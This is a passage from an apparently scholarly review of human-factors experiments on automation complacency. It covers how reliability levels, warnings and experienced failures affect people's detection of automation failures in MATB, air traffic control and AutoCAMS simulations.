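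Some of the same researchers had earlier studied systems that failed more often. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under both high and low workload. Even the best display was wrong in one case in 20, and participants could compare the displays to learn which one needed watching. In the 2023 experiment, all three feeds seemed perfect until one failed, so people couldn't learn from experience where to look.

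### Telling people when to expect a failure

When a system almost never fails, operators must learn about its weak points from sources other than experience. Pilots know that some conditions impair an instrument, and a controller may have heard that a conflict detector performs poorly with certain kinds of traffic. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested whether such knowledge helps.

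In one experiment, participants did a simulated air traffic control task with or without automation that detected and resolved conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. The automation worked every time for everyone who had it until it failed on one conflict. The experimenters changed only what they told participants to expect. They told some that reliability would stay the same throughout and others that it would vary. The failure came either when participants expected reliability to be high or when they expected it to be low.

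People were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. No participant had experienced an earlier failure, so the rarity of failures can't explain the difference. Participants' beliefs about the automation, or at least what the experimenters had said about it, changed how well they supervised it. Bailey and Scerbo's design could not separate this effect from the effect of rare failures.

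Students warned about low reliability might have monitored the automation more closely simply because they took the warning as an instruction to do so, whatever they believed about the system. The trust ratings are some evidence against this, because participants reported trusting the automation more when they expected it to be reliable. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since a warning about a specific period seems to improve detection either way, provided that somebody knows when the automation is likely to fail.

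Trust rose with time on the task before the failure, despite the instructions. People seem to trust automation more after a run of successes even when they have been told what to expect, so a warning given at the start of a shift may become somewhat less effective by the end.

Bowden and colleagues also looked at what people did with the effort that automation saved them. Participants with automation reported less workload and felt less engaged in the task, but they did no better on the tasks that remained manual. No measured gain on other work offset a missed failure, and participants appear not to have used their spare capacity.

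### When a second aid also fails

A common suggestion for helping people supervise automation is to add another aid that points out the problems the main automation is supposed to solve. In 2025, researchers at the University of Western Australia tested this with 192 people in simulated air traffic control.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, which reports another experiment at the university, describes a simulation of this kind. The participant sits at two monitors. One shows a map of the controlled sector, with aircraft moving one way along their flight paths. The other shows a strip for each aircraft, with its callsign, altitude and route, and a log of the participant's and the automation's actions. The participant accepts aircraft into the sector, hands them off when they leave, and intervenes in conflicts.

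The 2025 experiment used two aids. The simpler one highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, and participants resolved the conflicts themselves. The more advanced one resolved conflicts automatically. Participants had one aid or both, and the automation failed once. The researchers compared how many people missed the failure in each group, using the group with only the more advanced aid as the reference.

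| Aids available | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving aid only | Resolving aid | Reference |
| Both aids | Resolving aid only | 8 points lower |
| Both aids | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting aid only | Highlighting aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, people with both aids noticed the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolving aid, and fewer of them missed it. When the highlighting failed as well, people were worse off than if they had never had it. The researchers concluded that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. An aircraft without a highlight looked safe, much as the green "OK" light made a faulty gauge look normal in the 1992 experiment.

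The largest effect was in the group that had only the highlighting aid. If the figures are differences in percentage points, the miss rate in the reference group must have been at least 8%, because another group's rate was 8 points lower. That would mean about half or more of the people with only the highlighting aid missed the conflict. This is surprising at first, because researchers generally expect people to cope better with failures when the automation leaves more of the work to them, and these participants were still resolving every conflict by hand.

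Reliance on highlighting cannot fully explain the misses, because the highlighting failed in the same way for people who also had the resolving aid, and their miss rate was 27 points lower. People with highlighting alone had to resolve the other conflicts by hand, which may have left them less time to search the map for conflicts that were not highlighted. If so, competing tasks again increased misses, though here the competing work was part of the same job.

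The results also allow a rough estimate of when a second aid is worth having. Let *q* be the share of the resolving aid's failures in which the highlighting fails too. Adding the highlighting then changes the miss rate by −8 × (1 − *q*) + 15 × *q* percentage points. On these figures, it reduces missed failures only if *q* is below 8/23, or about 35%. Two aids that depend on the same radar data or conflict-prediction software could easily fail together more often than that. The threshold is uncertain, because if the researchers divided participants evenly, each group had about 48 people, and a difference of 8 points is only about four people.

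## Later tests of the effect of constant reliability

An experiment with one failure per session can't compare a program of constant reliability with one of changing reliability, because participants see too few failures to notice a difference. To check the 1993 result, researchers went back to programs that failed several times an hour. The result needed checking because it came from only 24 people and the screen layout may have contributed to it. The gauges were off to one side, while the tasks that participants did by hand were in the centre. Someone steering a target with a joystick might have missed a shifted pointer just because it was at the edge of their vision.

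Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand in four 30-minute sessions over two days. For six, the program caught 87.5% of malfunctions in every block. For the other six, its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, as in the earlier experiment. People again monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied, and the researchers found no sign that either group had sacrificed one task for another.

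This makes the position of the gauges an unlikely explanation. In a review of this work, *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) go further and attribute the misses to a failure of attention rather than to how people scan the screen. Moving the gauges can't establish that, because a person can look at the middle of a screen without looking at a particular pointer. The experiment also had only six people in each group, too few for a good estimate of the size of the effect.

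### A test with 80 people

Indramani Singh, one of the researchers behind the 1993 experiment, continued the work at Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi, India. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) tested 80 people, more than three times as many as in the original. After ten minutes of manual practice, participants trained for 30 or 60 minutes with the program running the gauges, then did two 30-minute sessions. For half of them, the program's reliability was constant at 87.5%, and for the other half it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%.

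The instructions were similar to those used in 1993 but perhaps firmer, since the researchers told participants to pay attention only to tracking and fuel management.

| Reliability | Failures detected after 30 minutes of training | Failures detected after 60 minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| Alternating | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Overall, participants detected 41% of failures under constant reliability and 59% under alternating reliability. This difference of 18 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report a variance ratio of 14.88 (with 1 and 76 degrees of freedom), which implies a standard error of about 4.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 28 points.

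The gap in 1993 was 49 points, far outside that interval. The two experiments differed in participants, training and number of sessions, any of which could matter. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they discover, because their results are usually statistically significant only when the difference is large. Constant reliability probably makes people miss more failures in this task, but 18 points is a better estimate of the increase than 49.

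Under constant reliability, detection fell by 23% to 40% over the blocks, while under alternating reliability it fell by about 4% or 5%. Doubling the training did not significantly change detection. The 2008 review describes an experiment from 2000 with a similar result. Participants practised all three tasks by hand for 30 or 60 minutes before the program took over the gauges. The longer practice did not improve detection, and people still missed more failures when reliability was constant. The review also describes a follow-up study in which pilots had similar difficulty detecting the program's failures.

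Participants with the alternating program also pressed keys more often when nothing was wrong. They may have looked at the gauges more often and so had more chances to mistake a normal fluctuation for a failure. They may also have become more willing to press a key when unsure, in which case some of their extra detections came from guessing rather than better monitoring. Fuel management was practically the same in both groups, so participants with the alternating program do not seem to have neglected it to watch the gauges.

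All of these tests used MATB and involved Singh. That is no reason to doubt the results, but research groups tend to keep the same software, instructions and habits, and an effect may depend on one of these without anyone noticing.

### How much the level of reliability matters

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, who had not taken part in the original work, repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 with eye tracking and ratings of trust. They found that the level of reliability also affected monitoring, which was worse when the program was highly reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no significant effect of reliability level in 1993, but they had tested only six people at each level.

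May and colleagues had already varied reliability over a wider range in 1993. People detected more failures when the program was less reliable, but even with a poor program they did worse than when they monitored the gauges without one.

In the largest experiment on this question, *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009) tested 120 students in three groups of 40. Each group used a program that caught 25%, 50% or 87.5% of malfunctions, and its reliability stayed constant for the whole hour. The last column of the table below is the omission probability multiplied by the share of malfunctions that the program missed.

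| Program's reliability | Failures detected | Omission probability | Malfunctions that nobody corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% | 27% |
| 87.5% | 42% | 58% | 7% |

People detected significantly more failures with the least reliable program than with the other two. Detection rates with the 50% and 87.5% reliable programs differed by only about three percentage points, which helps to explain the 1993 result. If the true difference is that small, groups of six had almost no chance of finding it.

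The worst program missed three malfunctions out of four, so participants had good reason to ignore it and watch the gauges themselves, yet they still failed to detect 41% of the malfunctions it missed. All participants had detected at least 60% of malfunctions in manual practice, because the researchers excluded people who scored lower. This fits May and colleagues' finding that people do worse with even a bad program than with none. But such a drop could occur without any automation, because some people pass a ten-minute test by luck and do worse later, and an hour of monitoring is more tiring than ten minutes.

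People missed a larger share of the better program's failures, but it failed so rarely that far fewer malfunctions went uncorrected. Deliberately making a program worse to keep its user alert would cause many more failures than the user's extra alertness could catch, at least at these levels of reliability.

Together with Bailey and Scerbo's results for highly reliable systems, these experiments suggest that detection changes little between about 50% and 90% reliability, improves when the program is obviously bad, and worsens when it is nearly perfect. No single experiment covers the whole range, so the lack of change in the middle could be partly due to comparing different tasks and people.

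### Constant reliability or fewer failures?

The level of reliability can confound tests of constant reliability. A program that alternates between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability is less reliable on average than one that stays at 87.5%, so its user sees more failures. If people are better at detecting failures when a program is less reliable, the alternating group should do better even if the alternation itself has no effect.

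The number of failures each person encountered shows which experiments have this problem. The figures for 2007 assume 16 malfunctions per block, as in the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Failures under constant reliability | Failures under alternating reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993, first ten blocks | 20 or 70, average 45 | 45 |
| Singh and colleagues, 1997, first ten blocks | 20 | 45 |
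| Singh and colleagues, 2007, all six blocks | 12 | 27 |

Only the 1993 experiment varied consistency while keeping the average number of failures the same. The 1997 and 2007 experiments had no group with constant low reliability, so in both, the alternating group saw more than twice as many failures as the constant group. Their results could come from the alternation, the extra failures, or both.

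The 2009 experiment can't settle this by itself because all its groups had constant reliability, although Singh and colleagues describe the result in their discussion as a difference between constant and variable reliability. But it is useful in combination with the 2007 experiment, which came from the same university and used the same task, amounts of training and two half-hour sessions. The groups with a constant reliability of 87.5% got almost the same score, 41% in 2007 and 42% in 2009, which suggests that the conditions were comparable.

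In the 2009 study, people whose program consistently caught 50% of malfunctions met about 48 failures and detected 46% of them. In the 2007 study, people with the alternating program met about 27 failures and detected 59%. The group that met more failures therefore did worse by more than 13 points, or nearly three standard errors if scores varied about as much as in 2007. This is evidence against the idea that a larger number of failures keeps people watching. People with the alternating program, which caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, did as well as those whose program caught only 25%.

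This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because the researchers did not assign people to one study or the other, but it agrees with the 1993 result for constant low reliability. Changing reliability seems to have a separate effect. A new experiment could confirm this fairly easily by comparing a program of alternating reliability with one that stays at 72%.

### Was it a fixed early attitude?

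Langer's idea that people form an early view and do not reconsider it does not easily explain the results for people whose alternating program started at 87.5% reliability. Their first ten minutes were the same as those of people whose program stayed at 87.5%. If ten minutes were enough to form a lasting view, both groups should have gone on to miss most failures.

In the 1993 experiment, the first ten minutes clearly did not fix people's attitude to the automation. Half of the alternating group started with the high reliability. If they had detected only 33% of failures, as the constant group did, the whole alternating group would have averaged at most about 67%, even if the other half had detected every failure. It averaged 82%. So either the attitude takes longer than ten minutes to form, or later experience can change it.

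A 1993 experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy, which Singh and colleagues describe in their review, suggests that later experience can change the effect of constant reliability. The program's reliability was 87.5% throughout. After 40 minutes, one group took over the gauges by hand for one ten-minute block, after a 30-second warning. In another group, people took over only if they had detected fewer than 55% of failures so far. The groups had performed about equally well up to that point. Once the program was running the gauges again, people who had taken over detected more of its failures.

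The program had not become any less consistent, so Langer's idea in its strict form would not predict an improvement. A defender could reply that ten minutes of manual work made people reconsider their first impression, which Langer's account allows. But if ten minutes of manual work can change an impression that formed over 40 minutes, that impression is hard to distinguish from an ordinary belief that people revise as they learn more.

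### Learning from recent failures

Another explanation is that people keep adjusting their expectations to what the program has done lately. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple formula called the delta rule:

new expectation = old expectation + *a* × (what happened − old expectation)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the prediction error, or how far off the person was. When the program does exactly as well as expected, the error is zero and the expectation stays the same.

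The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose three people start by expecting the program to catch 75% of malfunctions, they learn its true reliability at the end of each block, and *a* is 0.5. In the first block, a program that catches 87.5% does 12.5 points better than expected, so the new expectation is 75 + 0.5 × 12.5, or about 81%. If the program then catches only 56.25% in the second block, it does 25 points worse than expected. The table gives the absolute difference between expected and actual reliability in each block.

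| Block | Constant 87.5% | Constant 56.25% | Alternating, starting high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| Expectation after block 6 | 87% | 57% | 67% |

The person soon stops being surprised by either constant program but never stops being surprised by the alternating one, which leaves them wrong by about 20 points in every block.

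The results roughly fit the idea that people look at the gauges more when the program has recently surprised them. If so, both constant programs should lead to poor monitoring and the alternating one to good monitoring, which is roughly what happened. The gap should also open in the second block, when the alternating program first changes, and in 1993 it did. The experiments do not support the idea that people look more when they expect the program to do badly. People with the constant 56.25% program should then have been the most careful, because they had the lowest expectations, but in 1993 they did much worse than the alternating group. A comparison of the 2007 and 2009 experiments points the same way.

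Surprise can't be the only thing that affects how many failures people detect. A program that stays at 25% reliability should stop being surprising as quickly as any other program with constant reliability, yet people detected more of its failures. They may have watched more both when they expected the program to perform badly and when it had just surprised them.

The basic delta rule uses the same learning rate whether the world is stable or changing. More elaborate versions let people learn faster after large errors, for example by combining a slow learner with a fast one that takes over when the two disagree sharply. A person who learns this way would respond quickly when a program suddenly got worse. However, these models describe how people revise a belief, and applying them to the gauges requires assuming that people look at the program more closely while they are revising their opinion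 of it. This is plausible, but none of the experiments with constant and alternating programs tested it directly.

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated an operator with a network whose connections change with experience. The network essentially learned not to respond while the automation was in control. It reproduced the effect of constant reliability, the effect of a more complex set of tasks, and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator. Explaining all three with one mechanism is an advantage over a theory devised for only one of them. But the researchers knew these findings when they built the model, so it shows that learning could produce them, not that it does.

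### Learning when the failures are invisible

The illustration assumed that people know how well the program is doing. In MATB, they can see its successes but not the failures they miss.

The detection rates from 1993 give a rough idea of how much this matters. At constant low reliability, the program caught nine malfunctions per block and missed seven. A person who detected a third of those seven would see nine successes and about two failures, and might conclude that the program was about 80% reliable when it was actually 56% reliable. At constant high reliability, the same person would see 14 successes and fewer than one failure per block, so the program would appear about 95% reliable.

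Someone with the alternating program who detects 82% of failures gets a much more accurate picture of its reliability, which would appear to swing between about 90% and 61%, almost as widely as it really does.

A habit of not looking could therefore sustain itself until a sudden run of failures or a period of manual control interrupts it. This would explain why alternating reliability and manual control both improved detection, even if people don't form an attitude in the first few minutes.

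### How large a drop people notice

If surprise keeps people watching, a change in reliability has to be large enough for them to notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how large in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, using data from 60 people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time, usually over 60 trials. During the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was five or ten percentage points lower, with no on-screen notice of the change. Participants checked each of the aid's decisions and pressed a button when they thought it had become less reliable. Each person completed 12 such scenarios.

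Tan and colleagues fitted curves relating the size of the drop to the chance that a participant had pressed the button. By the end of the 100 trials, the log-odds of a report (the logarithm of the chance of a report divided by the chance of no report) were

−0.788 + 0.312 × drop, for an aid that started at 75%

−2.359 + 0.514 × drop, for an aid that started at 90%

where the drop is in percentage points. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance. An aid that started at 75% therefore had to lose about 2.5 points before a report became more likely than not, while one that started at 90% had to lose about 4.6.

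Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more inclined to dismiss early errors as random. But the curves also imply that, when reliability had not dropped, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a drop if the aid started at 75% reliability, and only a 9% chance if it started at 90%. A real drop of five points raised these chances to about 68% and 55%, increases of about 37 and 47 points. People with the better aid were less likely to report a drop, but they were arguably better at telling a real one from bad luck, probably because five extra errors in 100 stand out more against ten than against 25.

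People also needed time to notice a change in reliability. After only 20 trials, an aid's reliability would have had to drop by an estimated 16 to 18 points or so for a person to have a 50% chance of reporting the change. This figure is an extrapolation, because no aid's reliability dropped by more than ten points. A MATB block has 16 malfunctions, and the alternating program's reliability changed by 31 points from one block to the next. Someone who saw every outcome could probably have noticed a change of that size within a block or two. A gradual decline of a few points would be much harder to notice, especially for a person with two other tasks who isn't checking each decision. The benefit of alternating reliability may therefore depend on changes much larger than those in most real systems.

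Tan and colleagues also found that participants with either aid became more likely to report a drop in reliability as the evidence accumulated, which suggests that people can revise their first impression. But the reliability they first experienced still affected their reports after 80 and 100 trials.

### What people expect because of instructions

People can also form expectations from what others tell them. In the air traffic control experiment by Bowden and colleagues, warning participants that the automation had low reliability improved their detection of its failure. Because the automation failed only once, neither recent failures nor surprise could have produced the effect.

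The MATB results must have a different explanation, because nobody told those participants that the program's reliability would change from block to block. Bowden and colleagues' results also imply that an alternating program should improve detection only in its bad blocks, because people would watch closely when they expected low reliability and relax when they expected high reliability. The 1993 experiment did not produce this pattern. After the fourth block, the alternating group detected more than 80% of failures overall. Half of the group had the program at its better level in each block, and those people must have detected at least 60% of failures, even if the other half detected all of them. They were still watching during the good blocks, perhaps because they did not know when the next bad one would begin.

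Telling participants when the program will do badly might therefore help in some blocks and do harm in others. Participants who were told that the program would do well for ten minutes and then badly for ten might watch less during the good blocks than people who had to find out for themselves. Comparing informed and uninformed participants on the same alternating schedule would help to separate the effect of expectations from that of surprise.

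A companion paper by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation whose reliability depended on the circumstances. People were more likely to monitor the automation poorly when they had no explanation of why it behaved as it did. An explanation may be safer than a forecast because people then know what to look for, such as the conditions in which the automation tends to fail.

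General comments on performance seem to have little effect on detection. In a 2005 experiment that Singh and colleagues review, telling participants that they had succeeded or failed did not change how many automation failures they detected. Those who received positive feedback reported that the task took less effort afterwards.

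## Missed alarms in a simulated life-support plant

Experiencing failures during training may help people more than comments on their performance. Bahner and colleagues tested this with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support plant, by comparing students who had already experienced missed alarms with students who had only been told that the automated aid might fail.

Twenty-four engineering students attended two four-hour sessions on different days. The researchers excluded one for not following the set procedure for finding faults. On the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use a version of the aid that listed the repair steps but left the students to carry them out.

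The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. The groups differed in their training with the aid, which consisted of three 20-minute units with ten faults in total. The aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students, the warned group, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the other half, the experienced group. The experienced students also had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done, so that they would learn of any fault that both they and the aid had missed.

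The test took up 100 minutes of the second session and contained 14 faults, or about one every seven minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It raised no alarm at fault 10, worked again at faults 11 and 12, and raised no alarm at fault 13. At fault 14 it raised the alarm but named the wrong fault. By fault 10, students in the warned group had seen the aid handle 19 faults in a row correctly.

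| Missed alarm | Omission errors, warned group | Omission errors, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| First, at fault 10 | 80% (about 8 of 10) | 18.2% (about 2 of 11) |
| Second, at fault 13 | 22.2% (about 2 of 9) | 18.2% (about 2 of 11) |

Bahner and colleagues report only percentages, so the counts given here are the smallest plausible ones that fit. These counts add up to 21 students at the first missed alarm and 20 at the second, although 23 students remained in the experiment, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The counts for the first missed alarm are consistent with the researchers' significance test. If the training made no difference, a gap at least as large as 8 of 10 against 2 of 11 would occur less than 1% of the time.

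The missing students probably don't change the conclusion. If two of them had been in the warned group and both had caught the first missed alarm, the omission probability in that group would be 8 in 12, or 67%, and chance would still produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. But the 80% has a wide confidence interval, since one student more or less changes it by about ten points.

### What counted as a miss

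In AutoCAMS, the time students had to respond depended on the fault, unlike the fixed ten-second limit in MATB. They had to switch the system to alarm mode before a reading, such as the cabin's oxygen level, passed the outer boundary of its target range.

If a fault moves a reading toward the boundary at a steady speed, the student's time to respond is the distance to the boundary divided by that speed. For a hypothetical reading four units from the boundary, a fault that moves it two units a minute leaves two minutes, while a slow leak that moves it half a unit a minute leaves eight. Bahner and colleagues do not report how long students had at faults 10 and 13, so the 80% could mean that students overlooked a problem for less than a minute or for much longer.

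Someone who checked the right gauge every 30 seconds would catch only about a third of the malfunctions in MATB, but would catch every fault in a plant that allowed two minutes, provided they recognised the fault on sight. On this reasoning, an omission probability of 80% in AutoCAMS suggests poorer supervision than the same figure in MATB.

However, a MATB pointer shifts all at once, while a reading in the plant may drift. A student who opens the right reading shortly after a leak begins may therefore see a normal value. The student can notice the leak only once the change becomes recognisable, which could leave much less time than the full period before the reading reaches the boundary. A student who opens the graph of the past four minutes should find a slow drift easier to see.

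The rule in AutoCAMS is closer to what matters in a real plant, which is usually whether someone acts before the process becomes dangerous. It also makes the omission probability depend on which fault the experimenter chooses. Replacing a fast leak with a slow one would probably lead to fewer recorded omissions, even if the students supervised the plant in the same way.

Switching to alarm mode showed only that a student had noticed something wrong. The student still had to identify the fault without the aid's diagnosis and choose a repair. A student who clicked the icon in time but ordered the wrong repair did not commit an omission error, so the omission probability may understate how often students would fail to repair an unannounced fault correctly.

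### How often the students looked

Bahner and colleagues used mouse-click logs to count how often students checked the plant in the last two minutes before each of the first nine faults, while the aid reported no problem. The experienced group averaged 19.06 requests for information a minute, and the warned group averaged 14.43.

The experienced students made about a third more requests than the warned students. The difference was only just statistically significant, with a variance ratio of 4.37 against a threshold of about 4.32. The researchers found no significant change over the nine faults in either group. The warned students made fewer requests from the start and do not seem to have grown less careful as the aid kept working.

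Even so, the warned students made 14.43 requests a minute, or about one every four seconds, so it is hard to say they had stopped watching. Each reading stays open for ten seconds. If students did not click on readings that were already open, a warned student had about 2.4 readings in view at any moment and an experienced student had about 3.2. Students who missed fault 10 may have been looking at the wrong readings, or they may have opened the right one and not recognised that it was changing. The number of requests doesn't show which happened, because it includes clicks on healthy and faulty subsystems alike.

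Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often students had looked beforehand between those who caught the first missed alarm and those who missed it, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one. On the counts above, 11 students caught the failure, nine of them from the experienced group, and ten missed it, eight of them from the warned group. If every student had made requests at their group's average rate, those who caught the failure would have averaged about 18.2 a minute and those who missed it about 15.4. Given how much students varied, the standard error of this difference would be more than two requests a minute, so a real difference of three would usually not be statistically significant.

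The result therefore does not show that looking more often is useless, but it leaves open why the experienced group succeeded. Their extra requests may have helped them catch the fault, or their training may have taught them to recognise an unannounced fault from a reading that a warned student would have passed over. The second explanation is somewhat less likely because all the students had practised finding faults by hand on the first day. On that day, however, they weren't also learning to work with an aid that usually found the faults for them.

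The records and feedback also make the two groups harder to compare. Bahner and colleagues describe them only as a way to ensure that the experienced group noticed the missed alarms. If the warned students did not keep such records, the experienced group differed from them both in having met failures and in having practised accounting for every fault. Asking students to write down each fault may encourage them to search for faults, whatever the aid does. A third group that kept records and received feedback while using a perfect aid would separate these two effects.

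### The first-failure effect

The warned students did much better at the second missed alarm. Researchers call this pattern a first-failure effect, in which people cope worst with the first failure after a period when the automation has always worked. Discussions of it often cite a 1999 report by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh on how the reliability of cues affects their usefulness.

Detection may also have improved because fault 13 was easier to spot than fault 10. However, about two of the 11 people in the experienced group missed each fault, so the faults seem to have been about equally hard for people who had met missed alarms before. With so few misses, a moderate difference in difficulty could still go unnoticed.

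The improvement also can't have come only from students who caught the first failure. About seven warned students caught the second missed alarm, but only about two had caught the first. Even if the seven included two students who weren't in the first count, at least three people must have missed the first failure and caught the second. They presumably discovered the first fault too late to avoid an omission error, since a fault in a life-support plant normally keeps disturbing the readings until someone repairs it. In MATB, a missed malfunction disappeared after ten seconds.

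People probably change their behaviour after the first failure they notice, which may come long after the first one that occurs. This may explain why a first failure did not make people watchful in the 1993 MATB experiment, where those using automation with constant reliability kept missing most failures.

A larger AutoCAMS experiment tested the effect more directly, though with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) assigned 88 engineering students to four groups of 22. The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. This was its first failure for two of the groups, while the other two had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Within each pair, one group had seen five correct diagnoses before the final failure and the other had seen 20.

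Nine of the 44 students facing their first failure followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had already faced one (4.5%). The earlier failure seems to have protected students. Time spent with the aid can't explain the difference, because the researchers matched the groups on the number of correct diagnoses. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the probability of so large a difference in either direction is about 5% by an exact test if the earlier failure had no effect.

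Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If a longer run of successes made people steadily more careless, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20. The difference is too small to suggest that a longer run made them more careful, but Reichenbach and colleagues found no evidence that the length of the run mattered. This casts some doubt on the idea that the warned students in the 2008 experiment missed fault 10 because the aid had been right 19 times in a row, and they might have done almost as badly after five correct diagnoses.

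The first-failure effect does not appear in every experiment. In the 1989 radar experiment, all the students with an aid caught its first failure, but a quarter missed the second. They were slow to notice the first, so the long deadline may have hidden the effect. By the second failure, the decline in attention over two hours may have outweighed whatever they had learned from the first.

Other studies show that failures are harmful without showing that the first is the worst. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) on command and control decisions. Wrong recommendations from an aid made people's decisions less accurate than when they had no aid, and the harm was greatest when the aid recommended a single best decision. Comparing decisions made with good and bad advice does not by itself separate the first piece of bad advice a person received from later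 ones. Part of the harm could be a first-failure effect, or people could have kept making the same mistake.

Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, seem to have found less support for a large effect. Pilots in a simulator had to avoid another aircraft using a symbol that predicted where both aircraft were heading. In one of the two experiments, the prediction was occasionally wrong. The pilots knew how unreliable it was and appeared to divide their attention fairly sensibly between the predictor and the actual positions of the aircraft. Wrong predictions still made them perform somewhat worse, especially when the predictor forecast a more complicated conflict.

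Unlike the warned students in AutoCAMS, these pilots knew that the predictor made mistakes at a certain rate, so a mistake should not have surprised them much. The result is compatible with a first-failure effect that depends on surprise and shrinks when people already know roughly how often the automation fails.

### Warnings compared with experience

The 2008 experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because the researchers told both groups that the aid could fail. It compares a warning alone with a warning followed by two missed alarms. Most of the students who received only the warning missed the first failure, but without the warning, perhaps all of the students would have missed fault 10.

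The warning was also rather vague. The students knew that failures were possible, but the aid then worked perfectly throughout their training, which gave them reason to think failures were very rare. Someone who has seen an alarm miss two faults in ten has much more reason to search the plant between alarms than someone who believes it misses one in 1,000. The students who had experienced failures may have responded more to the higher apparent failure rate than to the emotional shock of a failure.

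More specific information seems to work better. In the air traffic control experiment by Bowden and colleagues, telling people when to expect low reliability helped them catch a first failure. The researchers did not compare this briefing with direct experience of failures, so a good briefing, which would be much cheaper, might help as much as experiencing two missed alarms in training.

The benefit of experience was also narrow. Missed alarms in training made students look around the plant more when there was no alarm, but did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly when there was one. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, wrong diagnoses in training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them look around more when there was no alarm.

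Research on warning systems similarly distinguishes reliance, which means taking no precautions because the system indicates that everything is fine, from compliance, which means acting when it gives a warning. A missed alarm is a reason to rely on the system less, but little reason to doubt the alarms it does raise. The AutoCAMS students appear to have drawn this distinction, although Muir and Moray had found in 1996 that distrust of one function could spread to others. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. Their results support this, but the number of possible failures grows with the number of functions, and in training operators can meet only the kinds of failure that their trainers have thought of.

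How long the benefit lasts is less certain. In the 2008 experiment, the experienced students saw the aid handle nine faults correctly before it failed again, yet only about two of 11 missed the failure. If the faults came at even intervals, the failure came roughly 70 minutes into the test. But the training had taken place earlier in the same session, so the experiment did not test operators who had last seen a failure months before.

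*How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers using automation, predicts that monitoring increases immediately after a failure and then declines slowly while the automation works properly. Reichenbach and colleagues observed a similar pattern in their students' trust ratings, which fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis. The ratings were still low after five correct diagnoses. They rose over the next ten but stayed below those of students who had seen no failure.

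Checking, by contrast, did not decline significantly over the two hours in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, either among students who had met an early failure or among the others. The first group opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, and the second opened 92.0%. People may keep checking an aid for a while after they start to trust it again. The gap between the groups was small, though, and the students had to pass a test of finding faults by hand before taking part. Operators who find checking harder might give it up sooner.

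The experienced group's extra requests for information may also have hurt their performance on other work, but one can't tell because Bahner and colleagues report no results for the two side tasks, the carbon dioxide log and the connection symbol.

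## Wrong diagnoses in the same plant

In Bahner and colleagues' missed-alarm experiment, the aid misdiagnosed fault 14, and 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the repair it suggested. An alarm had alerted the students to this fault, whereas they had to notice the faults with missed alarms on their own. A few clicks would also have shown them the readings that refuted the diagnosis. The aid had already missed two alarms during the test, so most of the students had probably seen it fail. Those who had also experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the others.

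Psychologists often attribute commission errors like these to automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own search for information. The term covers both people who accept the advice without looking at the evidence and people who see that the evidence contradicts the advice but follow it anyway. The click logs from AutoCAMS can help to distinguish the two.

### Scoring how well people check

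For each fault, the Berlin researchers worked out which readings an operator must open to confirm or refute the diagnosis with certainty. The verification score is the share of these readings that the operator opened between the alarm and the first repair order. For the most complex faults, which require two readings and two interventions in the system, the score also counts the interventions.

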